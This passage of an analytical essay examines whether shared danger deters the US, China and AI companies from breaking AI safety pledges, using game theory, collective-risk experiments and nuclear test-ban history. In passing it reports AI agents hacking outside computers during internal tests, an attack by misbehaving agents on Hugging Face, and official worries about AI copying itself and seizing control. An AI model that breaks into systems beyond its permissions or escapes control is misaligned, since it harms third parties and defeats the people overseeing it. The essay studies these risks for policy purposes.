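| 0.6 | 45% | Racing or pacing | About 1 month |
| 0.75 | 53% | Racing or pacing | About 3 months |
| 0.9 | 59% | Racing or pacing | About 7 months |
| 1.1 | 67% | Pacing only | Any length |

In the middle rows, the danger and the fear of discovery together deter cheating. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm that cheated and was never discovered would gain about 4 percent over pacing, so the prospect of discovery after several months is enough to deter it. At 0.6, the gain would be about 19 percent, and deterring the firm requires that its rival find out within a month. At 1.1, even undiscovered cheating is worth less than pacing, so the danger alone deters it.

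Even in the last row, the danger does not guarantee a safe outcome. When development is hidden, it remains stable for both firms to race, however high the hazard, because a firm that expects its rival to race cannot remove the danger by slowing down.

Companies usually deploy their models within months because they want customers. A government that builds AI for its intelligence services might hide it for years, so only the most extreme danger would deter that kind of cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to shorten the period of secrecy. METR has done some of this work at American companies, but the United States and China have no such arrangement with each other.

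Their model also assumes that a hidden system neither benefits its owner nor endangers anyone until it is deployed. But in summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers during internal tests, which suggests that systems can be dangerous before deployment. If hidden systems are dangerous from the start, the cheating state takes on the risk before it gains anything, which makes cheating less attractive. But the complying state then faces a danger it cannot detect.

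Once a breach has led to an open race, both sides may want to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how they might do so. In its model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and the danger comes only from pushing the technology further. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point at which either would stop if its rival stayed where it was. That point can still come very late. In one example, a firm whose rival never started would stop when the hazard reached about 0.43, while two competing firms continue until it reaches 0.8.

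If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they may never stop. A firm that halts first loses ground while its rival, unaware, keeps going and the danger continues. The firms can then end up racing until disaster strikes, which is eventually certain in the model. With faster news the race always ends, but each firm would like the other to stop first, so they may race for longer than they should.

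The outcome also depends on how strongly each firm suspects that the other will never stop. When that suspicion is strong, every stable outcome is a race to disaster, even if both firms would be willing to stop. When it is moderate, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, and quicker detection can at first make matters worse because it encourages each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. When it is slight, two firms that are willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. A state that discovers a secret breach has good reason to become more suspicious, so the breach may do the most damage later, when both states want to stop but neither dares to go first.

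## Do the people who decide treat the danger as their own?

In the models, each country or company is a single player that believes in the danger and counts all the harm it would suffer. In practice, a president, a party leader or the head of a company decides whether to skip a test. Danger restrains these people only if they believe in it and expect to suffer from it themselves. Their speeches are weak evidence of either, because a warning about AI is easy to give and can win allies or customers. Accepting a binding rule that slows their own side down is much better evidence.

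### What Beijing has said and done

At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi called for AI that is "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). He had reasons to say this whether or not he feared a loss of control. As Roytburg pointed out, his words closely matched what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before, and they let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. Xi also wanted Washington to loosen its chip export controls. In July China had launched an AI cooperation organisation with 29 member countries, and a reputation for caution would help it attract more.

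Chinese officials had been more specific at home. In September 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published an AI Safety Governance Framework. Its listed risks included AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself and trying to seize control from people. The September 2025 revision made preventing a loss of control a guiding principle. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brings risks the country has never faced before, and he called for early warning and emergency response. Diplomacy is a weaker explanation for these statements than for the White House remark, although the committee also published its framework in English.

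The framework is voluntary guidance. China's binding rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and deal largely with content. A developer whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment, but the rules exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, including undeclared internal models.

### What Washington has said and done

Two days before the summit, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology as it was and that China took the same position. His government's website for AI policy, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes a race for the technology and adds, "We intend to win it."

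American policy is less one-sided than these statements. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary of the administration's main strategy paper, lists removing regulations but also supporting safety evaluations and interpretability, the study of how an AI system arrives at its outputs. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their most powerful models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that had put speed first to beat China. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that the department's testing centre will examine models before release, under Biden-era agreements that Trump's officials renegotiated.

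In August the leading companies met officials at the White House, which led to a voluntary framework for government review of new models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish the details. Secrecy may protect useful information about weaknesses, but Beijing can draw little confidence from American tests if it cannot read their rules.

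Five days after the summit, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check again, and make a board committee responsible for all of this. The companies should also make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The accord is effectively a safety pledge, and unlike the Chinese rules, it covers training.

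Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. The accord created no new legal requirement, though it left room for a law later. The executive order he signed the same day requires federal agencies only to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Trump's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

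The firmest American duties on AI developers come from state laws. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose more about their safety work. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. It also covers models used only inside the company. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

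None of these national measures requires developers to test for loss of control. This could be because the two leaders don't believe in the danger or because they don't trust each other. Even a leader who took the danger very seriously would avoid binding his own companies if he expected his rival to ignore any rule, just as players in an assurance game don't cooperate when trust is low. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right from the leaders' conduct so far.

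### The proposal to pace the frontier

Company heads have talked about the danger more openly than either president. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of misbehaving agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

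His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with government help where competition law stands in the way. Third, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, but made no such promise about the other two.

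This is how a cautious player behaves in an assurance game, making smaller sacrifices alone but waiting for others to join before making larger ones. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give up neither "commercial advantage" nor the American lead, which is plausible only if the others slow down too.

Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back international work on the tools for pacing. Altman also said at the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. If that is true, he had more freedom to slow down despite competition than company heads usually admit.

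But OpenAI's record that autumn was mixed. On the day of the accord, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Altman said the same day that OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Meanwhile, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

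Critics suspected that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that the company proposing to pace the race was the one winning it. He added in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump was foolish to say no rules were needed, but did not want the rules to come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

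Extensive testing also suits companies that can afford it, as Roytburg noted. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that he worried more about a few companies and countries controlling AI than about powerful AI itself. When his staff tried to use closed American models against the July attack, the models' safeguards blocked them, and they turned to an open Chinese model.

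These criticisms are about motive and don't address how large the danger is. A leading company could want to keep its rivals behind it and also be frightened, and either motive would lead it to propose pacing. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the country ahead will pause at a much lower level of danger than the country behind, so we would expect a front-runner to propose pacing even if its fear were entirely sincere.

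The better test is what a company gives up when its rivals don't do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had several times sacrificed revenue or much of its lead. By November it had also begun working with embedded evaluators. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He instead proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and pace development as a whole. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

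### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Two companies have written into their safety policies what they may do if a rival is careless. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to lower those safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

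The second condition is met only if one careless developer already creates nearly all of the danger, as in a weakest-link risk. If the two developers' dangers were independent, a second careless developer would raise the total in the earlier example from 15 to almost 28 percent. That increase is not negligible, so OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards.

The weakest-link assumption is fairly reasonable for misuse. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon will use whichever model gives it, so strict filters on other models achieve little once an equally capable one is freely available. The assumption is more doubtful for loss of control, where it depends on whether the two companies' systems would fail for the same reason. OpenAI would be judging that question itself, when one of the answers would help it compete.

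The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage. Two companies with this clause could not drive each other's safeguards down, since neither may go below the other. But if a third company took no care, both could lower their safeguards to just above its level. The clause also does little about secret cheating, because OpenAI would have to confirm a breach before responding to it.

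From October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause. If a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that it would then add little to the risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and to press the US government to act. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from the stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

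This is Hirshleifer's lowest dyke again, but Anthropic also expected a developer that paused to lose its ability to do safety research at the front of the field. If so, a company that complied alone could lose its position and also make the world less safe. The argument holds only if the company would use its place at the front for safety work that others then adopt, and every company in a race has an interest in believing this about itself.

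### A company can lose only what it has

In the earlier example, cheating on a complying rival creates a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each country would lose 200. Suppose a single company runs each country's programme, and its owners receive half of whatever the country gains from AGI. Suppose also that a catastrophe would bankrupt the company and wipe out everything its owners had gained.

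| | Country | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if both sides comply | 60 | 30 |
| Payoff from cheating alone, before counting the danger | 80 | 40 |
| Loss in a catastrophe | 200 | Everything it has |
| Payoff from cheating alone at a 15 percent danger | 50 | 34 |
| Danger above which cheating no longer pays | 10% | 25% |

The country loses 10 by cheating, so the danger deters it, but the company gains 4 and cheats, even though a catastrophe would destroy it. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the country's threshold would fall to 5 percent. The company's would stay at 25 percent, because the smaller catastrophe would already bankrupt it and it could lose nothing more. The owners' share of the gains doesn't affect the company's threshold.

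Bankruptcy is also a severe outcome to assume. If the company expected a catastrophe to cost it only a fifth of its value, no probability of catastrophe would deter it from cheating. Basu recounts that OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face. The attack was not a catastrophe, but people are unlikely to have concluded from it that accidents ruin AI companies.

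Competition between companies in the same country widens the gap between a company's interests and the country's. When one American company overtakes another, most of what it wins comes from the company it overtook, so the United States gains little from the change of leader but still bears the added danger. Fudenberg and Koh's model includes only the firms' own lost profits. They note that firms would race in fewer circumstances if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

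A government that wants its pledge kept can try to make the company's loss resemble the country's. It could do this by punishing the breach itself, before any accident, because in the example a catastrophe leaves the company bankrupt and unable to pay for the damage. If inspectors catch 60 percent of breaches and a company that is caught keeps its head start, a fine of about 8, a fifth of what the cheating company expects to be worth, would remove the gain from cheating. For a company valued at $1.4 trillion, a fifth is $280 billion, far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

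No legislature is likely to set fines that high, but a regulator that could stop a company from selling its product would have comparable power. Amodei's June proposal to regulate advanced models as aviation authorities regulate aircraft is a step toward such a regulator. Karpf made much the same point about embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to supervisors inside banks. Banks listen to supervisors because a government can punish the banks severely, and an evaluator invited in by a company has no such power.

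Officials have a version of the same problem. Suppose the 15 percent danger is spread evenly over ten years, and an official who will leave office after two years can take credit for the whole lead immediately. Only 3 percentage points of the danger fall within his time in office, so he weighs an expected loss of 6 against a gain of 20. The total danger would have to reach 50 percent to deter him.

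This may apply more to Washington than to Beijing. Trump's term ends in January 2029, while China removed its presidential term limit in 2018, so Xi could still be in charge when a system built today goes wrong. But a ruler who stays in power can also control what the public learns about the cause, and so may still escape blame.

### Can leaders escape the worst case?

An obvious reply is that leaving office or spreading one's investments offers no protection against extinction. A president or company head would die along with everyone else, including his family. His private loss would then be as great as the nation's, at least if he values his own life more than a victory.

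Whether the danger deters a selfish leader depends partly on how many people the catastrophe would kill. Suppose a leader cares only about himself and thinks dying would be ten times as bad as coming first would be good. Cheating raises his chance of coming first by 25 percentage points. If cheating also creates a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, it stops being worthwhile for him once the catastrophe would kill about one person in six, assuming he is as exposed as everyone else. If guards, doctors and a shelter halved his risk of dying, the catastrophe would have to kill one in three. At a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, it would have to kill half the population even if he had no special protection.

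A wide range of harms fall between an accident that sets work back a few months and a disaster that nobody could escape. A collapse of the banking system or an epidemic with a few million deaths would be terrible for a country, but its leaders could survive it. The argument that nobody can escape does not apply to these harms. Some restraint would remain, because most leaders care about their citizens and even the selfish ones worry about losing power.

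It applies better to a permanent loss of control, even one that killed few people. If humanity survived with no real say over its future, the people who had the most power would lose the most. The Chinese Communist Party, which has ruled for more than 75 years, should find that prospect especially unwelcome. This may be one reason Chinese officials wrote about AI seizing control as early as 2024.

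Leaders would still have to believe that the extreme case could happen and that their own restraint would help prevent it. Basu cites a Reuters report that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The company's leaders evidently take the extreme case seriously and build advanced AI anyway. They may trust their own system more than a rival's, and they expect others to build AI if they stop. If a company head thinks a rival would create the same danger within months, fear of dying gives them no reason to hold back alone, but it does give them a good reason to want an agreement.

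## Do people hold back in experiments when the danger is shared?

Governments can disagree about how dangerous AI is, but researchers running an experiment can tell people exactly how likely a disaster is and what it would cost them, then watch what they do with real money. Most experiments on shared danger concern climate change or teamwork. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, the web page of a project that started in 2023, noted that nobody had yet used paid experiments of this kind to study AI risk. The project has since produced one, but the danger in it is not shared.

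### An AI race with a private danger

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up strangers online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more points in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, or half of that in a tie. Everyone who finished also received a flat £2.

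Unsafe play created a risk that a player who won or tied would lose everything they had earned in the race. This risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game, for someone who played unsafe in every round, and half that for someone who did so in half the rounds. A player who lost the race faced no such risk.

The table shows a player's expected points from a nine-round race, the average length under these rules. The last column shows how often people actually chose unsafely after the first round.

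| Highest risk | Both always safe | Always unsafe, rival always safe | Both always unsafe | Always safe, rival always unsafe | Unsafe choices made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

At 10 percent, always playing unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, players who had to commit to one strategy would be in an assurance game. Two reckless players would each expect 27.2 points at 60 percent and only 6.8 at 90 percent, so we might expect people to be much more careful in the last version.

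Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that people would play safe more often when the risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. They later added a 10 percent version. People played unsafe more often in that version, but the gap was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for players' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. South Africans made up 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent version and 23 percent in the 60 percent version, so it is hard to be sure that the lower risk caused the difference.

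Players may have shown so little caution because they could cheat in small amounts. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe round out of nine is enough to win by half a step and take the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent version, that round carries only a 10 percent risk, and it raises the player's expected score from 59 points to about 99. A government that planned to skip just one of its promised tests might reason the same way.

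In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, the best predictor of whether a player chose unsafe development was whether the rival had chosen it in the previous round. If the rival had, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of the 471 people recruited.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind played unsafe more often after a round in which both had played safe, but this result was only just statistically significant, and not significant when the analysis left out players' opening choices. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to play unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. They also warn against reading the patterns as cause and effect,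 because each player's choices depend on everything both players have done so far.

The experiment is good evidence about how people respond to danger and rivalry, but it did not test whether a shared loss restrains them. A player's unsafe choices never put the rival at risk, and the worst that could happen to someone who played safe was losing the race. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, had found that sharing the setback made no difference in the theoretical model behind the experiment. But the players in that model were simulated and copied whichever strategy did best, and real people might care more about what happens to the other player, or less.

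People have role-played an AI race with a shared danger, but not in a controlled experiment. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants explore how AI might develop. The paper's lessons come from interviews with three people who run the game, not from a count of players' choices. The game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, which may affect how people play.

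### Groups that lose together

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a 2008 experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues in which six players risked a shared loss. Each player started with €40, and the group had ten rounds to put €120 into a common fund, which would pay for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. In each round, a player could give nothing, €2 or €4. Players kept their remaining money if the group reached the target. Otherwise, they all lost it with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the experiment.

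A player who gave a fair share of €20 would keep the other €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody gave anything, each player could expect to keep €36 at a 10 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €4 at 90 percent. The group therefore had a clear financial reason to reach the target only at 90 percent. Most groups missed the target, and even at 90 percent only about half reached it.

That is a poor result, because the players should not have needed much trust. Suppose each player gives either €20 or nothing, and the group needs all six shares. At a 90 percent risk, a player who gives ends up with €20 if the other five also give, and with €2 on average if they don't. A player who gives nothing ends up with €4 on average. Giving is therefore better for anyone who sees more than about an 11 percent chance that all the others will give. Katzke and Futerman's optimistic example of an AI race also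 required about 11 percent trust, so an equally low threshold between the United States and China would not guarantee that both held back.

However, players in the climate fund experiment could make up for each other's missing money, so each could hope that somebody else would pay. A two-country pledge might not create that temptation, because extra tests in the United States would not make an untested Chinese system safe. The pledge may therefore be somewhat easier to keep than the climate fund was to fill.

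A later experiment, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, repeated the 90 percent version with unequal starting sums, from €20 to €60. In both this experiment and *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, another experiment on unequal players, the poor contributed more than their fair share. Two countries that start an AI race from different positions could also disagree about how much each should give up.

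*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected to happen, even if the players came from different cultures. The messages helped cooperative players keep contributing after the group had fallen behind, but did not change committed free riders. The regular US-China dialogue on AI might similarly help two governments that both want a pledge to work, but these results give little reason to think it would win over a government that already meant to cheat.

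### When nobody knows where the edge is

Milinski's players knew that €120 was enough. The economist Scott Barrett points out that the United Nations climate convention also implies a threshold, a concentration of greenhouse gases beyond which climate change becomes dangerous. Nobody knows exactly where that threshold is. In 2012 he and Astrid Dannenberg tested how much this uncertainty matters. When players knew where the threshold was, fear of crossing it made them almost certain to cooperate. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold was.

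Suppose ten players can each buy units of safety for €1 apiece, and a disaster costs every player €30 if the group buys fewer than 100 units. This is an assurance game, because buying safety is worthwhile only if the others buy enough too. If the others each buy 10 units, a player who buys 9 instead of 10 saves €1 but loses €30. If the others buy far too little, a player's own purchases are wasted.

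Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 units. A player who buys one unit fewer raises the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That costs the player €0.30 on average and saves €1, so the player cuts back, and the other nine have the same reason to do so. Each cut saves one player €1 but costs the ten players €3 between them, so they are again in a prisoner's dilemma.

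Uncertainty about the damage does not have this effect. If the disaster is equally likely to cost each player €20 or €40, a player who withholds €1 that the group needs to reach a known threshold still loses €30 on average.

Losing control of an AI system is more like the uncertain threshold than the known one. Nobody knows how capable an untested system must be before people can no longer stop it, or which skipped test would have revealed the problem. A government can always tell itself that one more shortcut will probably be harmless, which would be much harder to believe if all the danger lay at a known point.

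But an uncertain threshold need not ruin a pledge. If the disaster in the example cost each player more than €100, an extra percentage point of danger would outweigh the €1 saved, so nobody would gain by cutting back. The cheating state in the RAND model is also unsure whether its system will cause a catastrophe, but a large enough loss still deters it. Two countries also have more reason to keep a pledge than ten players do, because if a catastrophe harmed both equally, each would bear half the damage from its own cheating, while each player in the example bears only a tenth.

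If the players could narrow the threshold down to a range of fewer than 30 units, each unit would again reduce the danger enough to be worth buying. Halving the range strengthens a player's incentive as much as doubling the size of the disaster. Safety research that showed the level of capability at which AI systems start to escape their controls might therefore strengthen a pledge as much as new evidence that the worst case is terrible. But such research could also tempt a government that felt sure of the threshold to skip every test it thought unnecessary.

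### Large groups and fixed pairs

In the climate experiments, players could add their efforts together. van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a weakest-link game, where only the lowest effort counts. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives the details. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. In each round, a player earned

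$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort).

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Someone who chose 7 while another player chose 1 earned $0.10. After each round, the players learned the lowest effort in their group. A typical session lasted two hours, and a player could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in total.

In groups of 14 to 16, 72 percent of the players fell to the lowest effort within ten rounds. They understood the game, since 96 percent were choosing the highest effort by the fifth round when the experimenters made effort free. When effort became costly again, 84 percent dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds. Their success while effort was free had given them no lasting trust in one another. This is discouraging for the hope that Washington and Beijing could start with agreements that require little sacrifice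 and build up to ones that require more.

Some of the same students then played in pairs. When the pairs stayed together, 90 percent of players reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but effort varied with no clear trend when partners changed every round.

Group size matters partly because a player in a larger group needs more trust in each of the others. Suppose players consider only the highest and lowest efforts. The highest is the better choice if there is at least a 50 percent chance that everyone else will choose it too. A player in a pair therefore has to be 50 percent sure of one person, while a player in a group of 15 has to be about 95 percent sure of each of the other 14, if they choose independently.

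The United States and China look like a fixed pair, which is the most hopeful case, but each state's pledge depends on the companies that build its AI. If carelessness by any one of the six companies in the White House accord or the 17 behind the Chinese commitments could cause a catastrophe, and each company faced the payoffs of this game, a company would have to be about 97 percent sure that each of the others would hold back. If the governments policed their own companies well, the game would again be closer to one between two players.

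The students were also not competing to win anything, so we should probably expect worse results from two rivals in a race than from the fixed pairs.

Later research suggests that large groups don't always fail. Some did better when they played many more rounds or could choose their partners. The economist Chris Starmer and his co-authors found, in work that included a replication planned in advance, that close-knit groups were very likely to reach a good outcome. The main reason seemed to be what members believed about each other, rather than how much they cared for each other. That would be encouraging for two governments that dislike each other but could still learn what to expect. However, an earlier experiment had found that an online chat could create a group identity and so improve cooperation in a weakest-link game, and a later attempt to replicate this result failed.

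### What secrecy would change

In the AI race experiment, each player saw the rival's last move, total progress and level of risk after every round. Players in the weakest-link game learned the lowest effort immediately, so in a pair, a player who had chosen 7 knew exactly what the partner had chosen. A state that trained an undeclared model would not give its rival this kind of information.

Secrecy could strengthen or weaken restraint. People in the AI race experiment often played unsafe after seeing their rival do so, and a hidden breach would not provoke that response until somebody discovered it. But players who kept the same partner could see that the partner was cooperating, which probably helped them reach the highest effort together. Two governments that cannot see each other's restraint would have to rely on what they already believe. Fudenberg and Koh found in theory that hidden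 capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, but none of these experiments tests that prediction directly.

The small stakes matter less than they might seem to, because multiplying every payoff in these assurance games by a million would not change how much trust is required, at least for players who care only about their average earnings. A loss far greater than the prize is harder to reproduce. A player in the AI race who suffered the setback still went home with the flat £2, and Milinski's players could lose only money that the experimenters had just given them. Their losses were capped, like those of a company that can go bankrupt but cannot pay for the damage it causes, so people who faced a real catastrophe might be much more careful.

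The experimenters also used dangers of 10 to 90 percent and stated them exactly, while many forecasts of extinction from AI are lower and experts dispute them. People may treat a small chance of an enormous loss differently from a large chance of losing £2. But a government can persuade itself more easily than a player can that the danger is not real. In Milinski's experiment, about half the groups failed even though nobody could dispute the 90 percent danger.

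Students and online volunteers are also poor substitutes for a government, which has advisers, rival ministries and months to decide. The exact percentages are unlikely to hold for the American or Chinese government. The differences between versions of the same game deserve more weight, because the same kind of people played each version. A government, like a student, will probably find it easier to cooperate with one familiar partner than with fifteen, and easier to avoid a danger if it knows where that danger begins.

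Players in the AI race and weakest-link games had not promised anything, so these results cannot show how much a pledge would add to their restraint. In a closer test, two players would promise to play safe, their choices would stay hidden for several rounds, and an unsafe choice by either player would endanger both. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments and monitoring to their game, which would provide part of that test.

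## Did danger to themselves stop states from breaking earlier agreements?

Governments have broken promises, or let their companies break them, even when doing so endangered their own people. The stakes were higher than in experiments, where volunteers can lose only a few pounds. The fullest records concern underground nuclear tests, because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to keep the radioactivity from them inside their own borders.

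### The treaty on nuclear tests

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. The fallout fell on the testing countries as well as everyone else. In 1954 an American test gave radiation sickness to the crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat. Rain containing debris from a Soviet hydrogen bomb also fell on Japan. The Federation of American Scientists says public alarm grew as people learned that the debris had reached every part of the world.

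The danger restrained governments only for a time. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. That October the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, of about 50 megatons. In August 1963 the three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

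By then the signatories had a safer way to test. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1989) describes how American engineers set off a 1.7-kiloton device inside a Nevada mountain in 1957, kept the radioactivity in the rock and still got their measurements. The signatories could therefore avoid most of the fallout and go on developing weapons. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. From 1966 France held these tests in the Pacific, half a world away from Paris, while China tested on its own territory.

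### How both sides handled the leaks

The treaty allowed underground tests only if no radioactive debris spread beyond the testing country's borders. The first serious breach came on 15 January 1965, when the Soviet Union used a buried nuclear charge to dig a reservoir in Kazakhstan and threw radioactive material into the air. Four days later the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1965) announced that American instruments had detected the leak, at levels too low to cause measurable exposure. The State Department asked Moscow for an explanation.

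The two governments later kept most of their complaints private. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) quotes an American document on a "gentleman's agreement" not to publicise leaks, which spared both governments criticism of nuclear testing in general. Each could still detect the other's leaks by sampling air outside its borders, but a state that leaked usually faced nothing worse than a diplomatic note.

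Washington sent many of these notes. In January 1975 it told Moscow that American experience had shown that proper precautions could prevent leaks across borders (*Telegram 12344 From the Department of State*, 1975). By that December it had complained about 22 Soviet explosions, including three from the previous four months (*Telegram 301860 From the Department of State*, 1975). Moscow replied in April 1976 that it had taken every necessary precaution and broken no agreement, and that its own monitors had found radioactive products from two American tests in January and February of that year (*Telegram 92577 From the Department of State*, 1976).

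The dispute was partly about wording, because the English text of the treaty bans radioactive "debris" abroad, while the Russian text uses a word for fallout. A Soviet official could therefore accept that a little radioactive gas had crossed the border and still deny a violation. The US government called the leaks "inconsistent with" the treaty but did not directly allege a violation.

Records published after the Cold War support the American complaints. *The Containment of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Adushkin and Leith, 2001) lists a release of almost 300,000 curies (a measure of radioactivity) from one of the three 1975 tests, at the Arctic site of Novaya Zemlya. It also cites a Russian review that found identifiable fallout abroad from only one test at the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, which was the reservoir explosion of 1965.

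### Did the harm at home make testers careful?

In the United States, an accident at an underground nuclear test did. On 18 December 1970, the Baneberry test opened a crack in the Nevada desert and sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet into the air. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, it released 6.7 million curies, over a hundred times the total from all American underground tests from 1971 to 1988. The accident exposed 86 workers to radiation, and Canadian authorities detected particles that had drifted over their border. The government stopped testing for seven months and rewrote its procedures.

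Even then, officials knowingly took risks. Before a test in November 1971, their safety panel thought a slow leak very likely but did not expect it to be detectable off the site. The officials went ahead because they thought the results were worth the risk, and radioactivity did spread beyond the site.

The treaty also conflicted with the American government's hope of using nuclear explosives for large digging projects, such as a second canal through Panama. State Department records show that officials discussed amending the treaty to allow this. A trial explosion in December 1968 released radioactivity outside the test site. *The Nuclear Testing Program* recounts that the government approved no more such trials, partly for that reason.

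Soviet tests kept leaking for longer. One test at Novaya Zemlya released about two million curies in October 1970, and another released more than one million in October 1984. Russian scientists maintain that they had solved the problem by the second half of the 1980s, though Adushkin and Leith list a significant leak at Novaya Zemlya in 1987. If planners expected radiation beyond the site to exceed the legal dose, Soviet ministries could issue a special permit for the test.

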